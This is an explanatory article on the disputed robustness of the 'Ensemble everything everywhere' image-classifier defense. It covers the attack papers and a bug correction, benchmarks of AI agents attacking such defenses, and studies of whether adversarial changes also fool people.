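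Expectation over transformation reduced accuracy by another 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, so these drops, which may seem small for a defense with so much randomness, might have been larger if the averaging had come first. Further tuning then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.5% to 11.3%. An evaluator who had all the right ideas in place but stopped before this tuning would have reported more than twice the final accuracy.

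### A second team

Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein in Tübingen and Francesco Croce at EPFL in Lausanne had been evaluating the defense at the same time, and they joined the February version as co-authors. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, thus helped show how far it had overestimated the defense's robustness.

Their attack was a variant of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. It starts with a larger limit than the rules allow and shrinks it to 8/255 as it runs. For example, it might allow changes of 16 color steps at first, then 12, then 8. Adversarial images are much easier to find within a wide limit, and keeping an image misclassified as the limit shrinks can be easier than starting from the original photograph. The method is legitimate because only the final image counts, and that image is within the limit.

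Combining the two teams' attacks lowered the figures by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that similar attacks would not lower them much further, though a different approach might.

### How much resistance was left

The defense started from very different clean accuracies on the two datasets, so the remaining 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100 are different shares of the images it had classified correctly. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* counts every image that the model misclassifies after the attack as an attack success, including those it got wrong to begin with. On CIFAR-100 this gives a success rate of 86.4%, although the model had misclassified 35.9% of the images before the attack. Of the images the model had classified correctly, the attack changed the answer on about 79% for CIFAR-100 and 88% for CIFAR-10.

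An undefended network has essentially no robust accuracy, so the defense provides some robustness. But the adversarially trained network from 2018 has about four times this defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The evaluation used 100 images, so a score of 10.9% has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%. For 13.6%, the interval is about 7% to 20%. These intervals are far too wide to rank this defense against another weak one, but they easily rule out the original scores.

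A more serious limit is that the attackers trained their own models from the code released with the defense, and these differed from the strongest models in the original paper. Under AutoAttack, the attackers' models reached 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.12% and 46.29% for the paper's single ResNet152 self-ensembles. This is only slight evidence that they had not picked an unusually weak version, since AutoAttack had proved unreliable. Fort ran his own adaptive attacks on the version with all 54 layers and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible, because the larger model may be more robust or his attacks may have been weaker than the February ones. Running the February attack on his model would settle the question.

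### Could an AI agent have done it?

The attackers didn't need a new technique, because transfer attacks, expectation over transformation and long runs of PGD had all been in use for years. They needed the skill to recognize which of these to use against this defense. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate that step. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it.

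AutoAdvExBench draws on 46 papers, selected from more than 600,000, that each present a defense against adversarial images with code that could still be run. It includes 51 implementations from these papers and 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. An AI agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images that stay within a limit on how much they can change. The agent succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The test is unusually close to real research because researchers in this field publish attacks like these.

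In March 2025, the best agent on the real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51 defenses (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 18 exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, so success on tidy teaching code poorly predicted success on researchers' own code. Attacking one defense cost between about $0.50 and $4.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which shows where the best agent failed. It got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. A single gradient step then succeeded against 13, and a full PGD attack against 11. Many failures were therefore ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But when PGD failed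 because a defense had masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Including a published attack on the defense in its instructions didn't help much.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" was one of the 51. Only one of the six agent setups produced a result against it, and that attack lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. By then, human researchers had lowered a similar model's accuracy to about 11%.

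The scores rose quickly. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises. Taking the best result from several agents raised these scores to 37% and 87%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models. The paper describes this as a step towards automating adaptive tests.

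### A recent defense with the same warning sign

Adaptive tests are still not routine. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a classifier whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbors' states closer to its own. Like "Ensemble everything everywhere", it uses randomness and needs no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack's version for randomized models, it scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, both above the best scores on the leaderboard.

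Habibi and colleagues ran several further checks, including PGD with up to 100 steps and an attack that uses no gradients, but no attack designed for their model. The attack without gradients did less damage than AutoAttack, which they rightly count as a good sign, since the reverse would suggest gradient masking. Their transfer test did suggest masking, because images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, 6 points lower than AutoAttack did with full access to the model. That is already below the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71%, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. A simplified copy of the defense, like the averaging copy that got past CrossMax, would probably produce more damaging images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no oscillators.

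## The error in the first attack and the dispute over what counts as success

The first version of the attack paper, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once: Ensemble everything everywhere is not robust*, came out on 22 November 2024. It reported that the attack reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. But the attack had exceeded the 8/255 limit on perturbation size, in at least one case by a factor of ten.

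### How the limit grew

The attack ran PGD several times in a row. Each run clipped its own changes correctly, but the code connecting the runs had a mistake. After the first run, each run started from the previous run's output and measured its 8 steps from there, rather than from the original photograph.

A red value of 120 could thus reach 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. After $n$ rounds a value could have moved by $8n$ steps, or 160 steps after the default 20 rounds. Fort ran the code and found close to this growth, with the largest change being about 15.8 steps after the second round, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. He also published one of the attack's images, which had a change of about 83 steps and clearly visible noise.

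An attack allowed to make changes that large can turn any photograph plain gray in sixteen rounds, so a score near zero is hardly evidence that the defense is weak. In May, Carlini (2024) had used the gray-image argument in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* to show that the reported accuracy of a defense for classifying handwritten digits was impossibly high. Half a year later Carlini was one of the four attackers, and the team missed a similar problem in its own code. A score near zero probably looked normal to them because so many earlier defenses had scored that low.

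Fort noticed the problem shortly before the December 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. His own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the changes, gave results that didn't match the published ones, so he read the attackers' code. Zhang agreed with him by email on 10 December. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." Fort published his note about the error on 22 January 2025, and the corrected paper followed in February.

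### What the correction changed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues gave the corrected paper a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They also weakened their claim from saying that the defense wasn't robust to saying that its inventors had overclaimed and that the remaining robustness was very small. They thanked Fort for finding the bug.

The tables in the two versions differ only in the last stages, with identical figures for plain PGD, the transfer attack and averaging over random runs. The evidence of gradient masking came from these earlier stages and from separate diagnostic tests, so the correction did not affect it. In the first version, two more stages of fine-tuning and restarts produced the near-zero scores. The corrected version replaced them with more PGD steps, more averaging and a different loss function, which left scores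 of 11.3% and 13.8%. On CIFAR-100, the last stages appeared to lower the score by 19 points in the first version, but lowered it by 6 in the corrected one.

The best reason to trust the first team's corrected figures is that a second team got similar results with a separately developed attack, which is unlikely to share the same bug. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had already posted a comment titled "Robustness evaluation seems invalid" on a public peer-review site in 2024. It described the same method of making adversarial images against a copy of the defense without CrossMax, then using them on the full defense. Their attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, within three percentage points of the first team's corrected results.

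To avoid repeating the error, the first team split the work between two programs. One runs the attack and saves the final images to disk. The other loads those images and only tests them against the original defense and the original data. It has no access to the intermediate images, so it can't use one of them as the starting point by accident. Comparing a few saved images with the original photographs would have exposed the November error.

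### Fort's result for a larger model

Fort's preliminary figure for the 54-layer version, above 20% on CIFAR-100, is a fair answer to a claim of 0.3%. It is also a large concession, since the original paper had reported 46% to 48%. At around 20%, the defense would have about half the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-100 leader. By January 2025, both sides had results showing that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of this kind of model.

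Fort didn't report how many images he used, how long the attack ran or any result for CIFAR-10. Outsiders couldn't check the figure or properly attack the larger models themselves, because the models and their training code weren't public when the corrected paper came out. Carlini describes a worse case. The inventors of the digits defense answered his first attack by adding a component, and when he broke that too, they announced another fix but supplied no code for over six weeks. The original paper had already described the 54-layer model, so Fort wasn't changing his defense in response to an attack.

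Neither side reported an adaptive attack on the versions with light adversarial training, which had the highest scores in the original paper. Those scores warrant caution. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the combined model's adversarial examples.

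### Do people see the change too?

Fort also questioned whether every successful attack is a failure of the model. The usual limit on how much an attack may alter an image is meant to allow only changes that leave people seeing the same class. He wrote that attacks on his model "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well, and that researchers may need to stop counting such cases as failures. Excluding them would restore much of the defense's score only if they made up a large share of the successful attacks on it.

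Fort's evidence was two images he showed during a lecture at EPFL in November 2024. The attack had changed the model's answer from house to road on one and from sea to mountain on the other. The audience chose from a short list of classes, and most people picked the same wrong class as the model. He doesn't report how many people answered or what they would have said about the unaltered photographs.

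The choice of images and labels can decide the result of such a test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports an experiment with ten abstract patterns that a network confidently assigned to familiar classes. People chose between the network's label and three others for each pattern. When the other labels were picked at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fitted the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a glowing orange curve could be a volcano, but also a table lamp. Replacing the patterns with others that the network put in the same classes could push agreement below chance. Slightly altered photographs are different from abstract patterns, but the lecture's choice of images and labels could have affected its result in the same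 way.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the current CIFAR-10 leader, ran a much better test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They took all 2,629 test images that their model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255 and had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the attacked versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and did 25% worse than on the unaltered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of them (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

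Fort is right that a change within the limit can alter what people see, and it makes sense not to blame a model for that. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark. But when they removed them, their own model's robust accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49%. The count is also rough, since all three people belonged to the research team.

A similar adjustment would raise the robust accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" only slightly. In the Bartoldson study, 28% of the misclassified images were invalid. If the share were the same for this defense, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 would rise from 13.6% to about 18%, and Fort's 20% to about 26%. About 83% of the misclassified images would have to be invalid to raise the 13.6% to the 47.9% that AutoAttack had measured. The share may well be higher for this defense than for an adversarially trained network,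 but two images are not enough evidence that it is close to 83%.

Controlled experiments with larger photographs also suggest that these changes affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. When the researchers computed the change on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. However, people needed changes about twice as large as the networks did, and the limit on the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) was looser than usual. It was 30, which is enough to move every color value by about 20 steps.

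Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used changes of 2 to 16 steps. People saw two nearly identical altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They favored the copy that the attack had pushed toward "cat", but only by about 3 to 7 percentage points. People who are simply asked what a photograph shows still nearly always name the original object.

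The newest study tested more generally whether robust models divide images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to which two robust classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because one of the two classifiers always matches the person's choice. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because the researchers hadn't used those models to make the images. These models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A robust model can therefore match many of people's judgments and still draw the boundaries between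 categories differently.

### Do readable changes indicate robustness?

The attackers also dispute Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which infers robustness from image changes that people can interpret. A model's gradients are interpretable if following them toward a class adds features that people associate with that class. The attackers reply that robust models often have interpretable gradients, but that a model can have them without being robust.

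The part that both sides accept has good support. Researchers first saw readable gradients in adversarially trained networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. But there are exceptions. When Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise until a network with 43.21% robust accuracy confidently assigned it to a class, the result still looked like noise for every CIFAR-10 class. With a network at 71.07%, they got recognizable images for only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. "Ensemble everything everywhere", at about 11%, turned a gray square into suggestive patterns. The procedures differed, but the order of these models by readability clearly doesn't match their order by robustness.

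The attackers also cite two cases as evidence that a model can have readable gradients without being robust: their own result and ME-Net, an older defense that randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported about 52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, compared with 45% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, which reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained version to 32% and that of the versions without adversarial training to between 13% and 15%. They then attacked the underlying network without the deletion step, and its accuracy stayed at about 10% even though its gradients were highly readable.

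In another of the thirteen cases, the defense used an adversarially trained detector for each class. An attack on a detector, with no limit on how much it could change the image, produced recognizable images of the detector's class. Tramèr and colleagues took this as good evidence that the defense was robust, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. But an attack with a better loss function reduced its robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

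The attackers also cite Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, who in fact answer their title's question with a yes. They trained networks to have readable gradients without using any attacked images, by adding a second term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_c(x),\; g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

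Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The added term is smallest when the network's gradient points the same way as $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The simplest choice of $g$ points from the image toward a training image of class $c$. A better one comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

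On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The simple directions raised this to 7.5–13.5% and the diffusion model raised it to 24%, while adversarial training reached 37.6%. Larger values of $\lambda$ made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. But the simple directions left a vision transformer at about 0.2%, so they don't reliably improve robustness. All of these accuracies are upper bounds from a standard attack, and a stronger attack could lower them.

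Ganz and colleagues' results therefore support a weak form of the hypothesis, in which readable gradients tend to come with some robustness, often between 10% and 25% on CIFAR-10. "Ensemble everything everywhere" and ME-Net also fit this weak form. None of these cases supports the much stronger form that made the hypothesis interesting.

The hypothesis is also hard to test, because it concerns all the changes that can fool a model, and people can only look at the ones an attack has found. If gradient masking hides the meaningless changes, a weak attack will find mostly readable ones, and the model will look better than it is. When Zhang and colleagues looked at the images from their corrected attack, some of the changes were readable, such as one that gave a cat the features of a dog, but others weren't. It is therefore doubtful that this defense ever met the hypothesis's condition.
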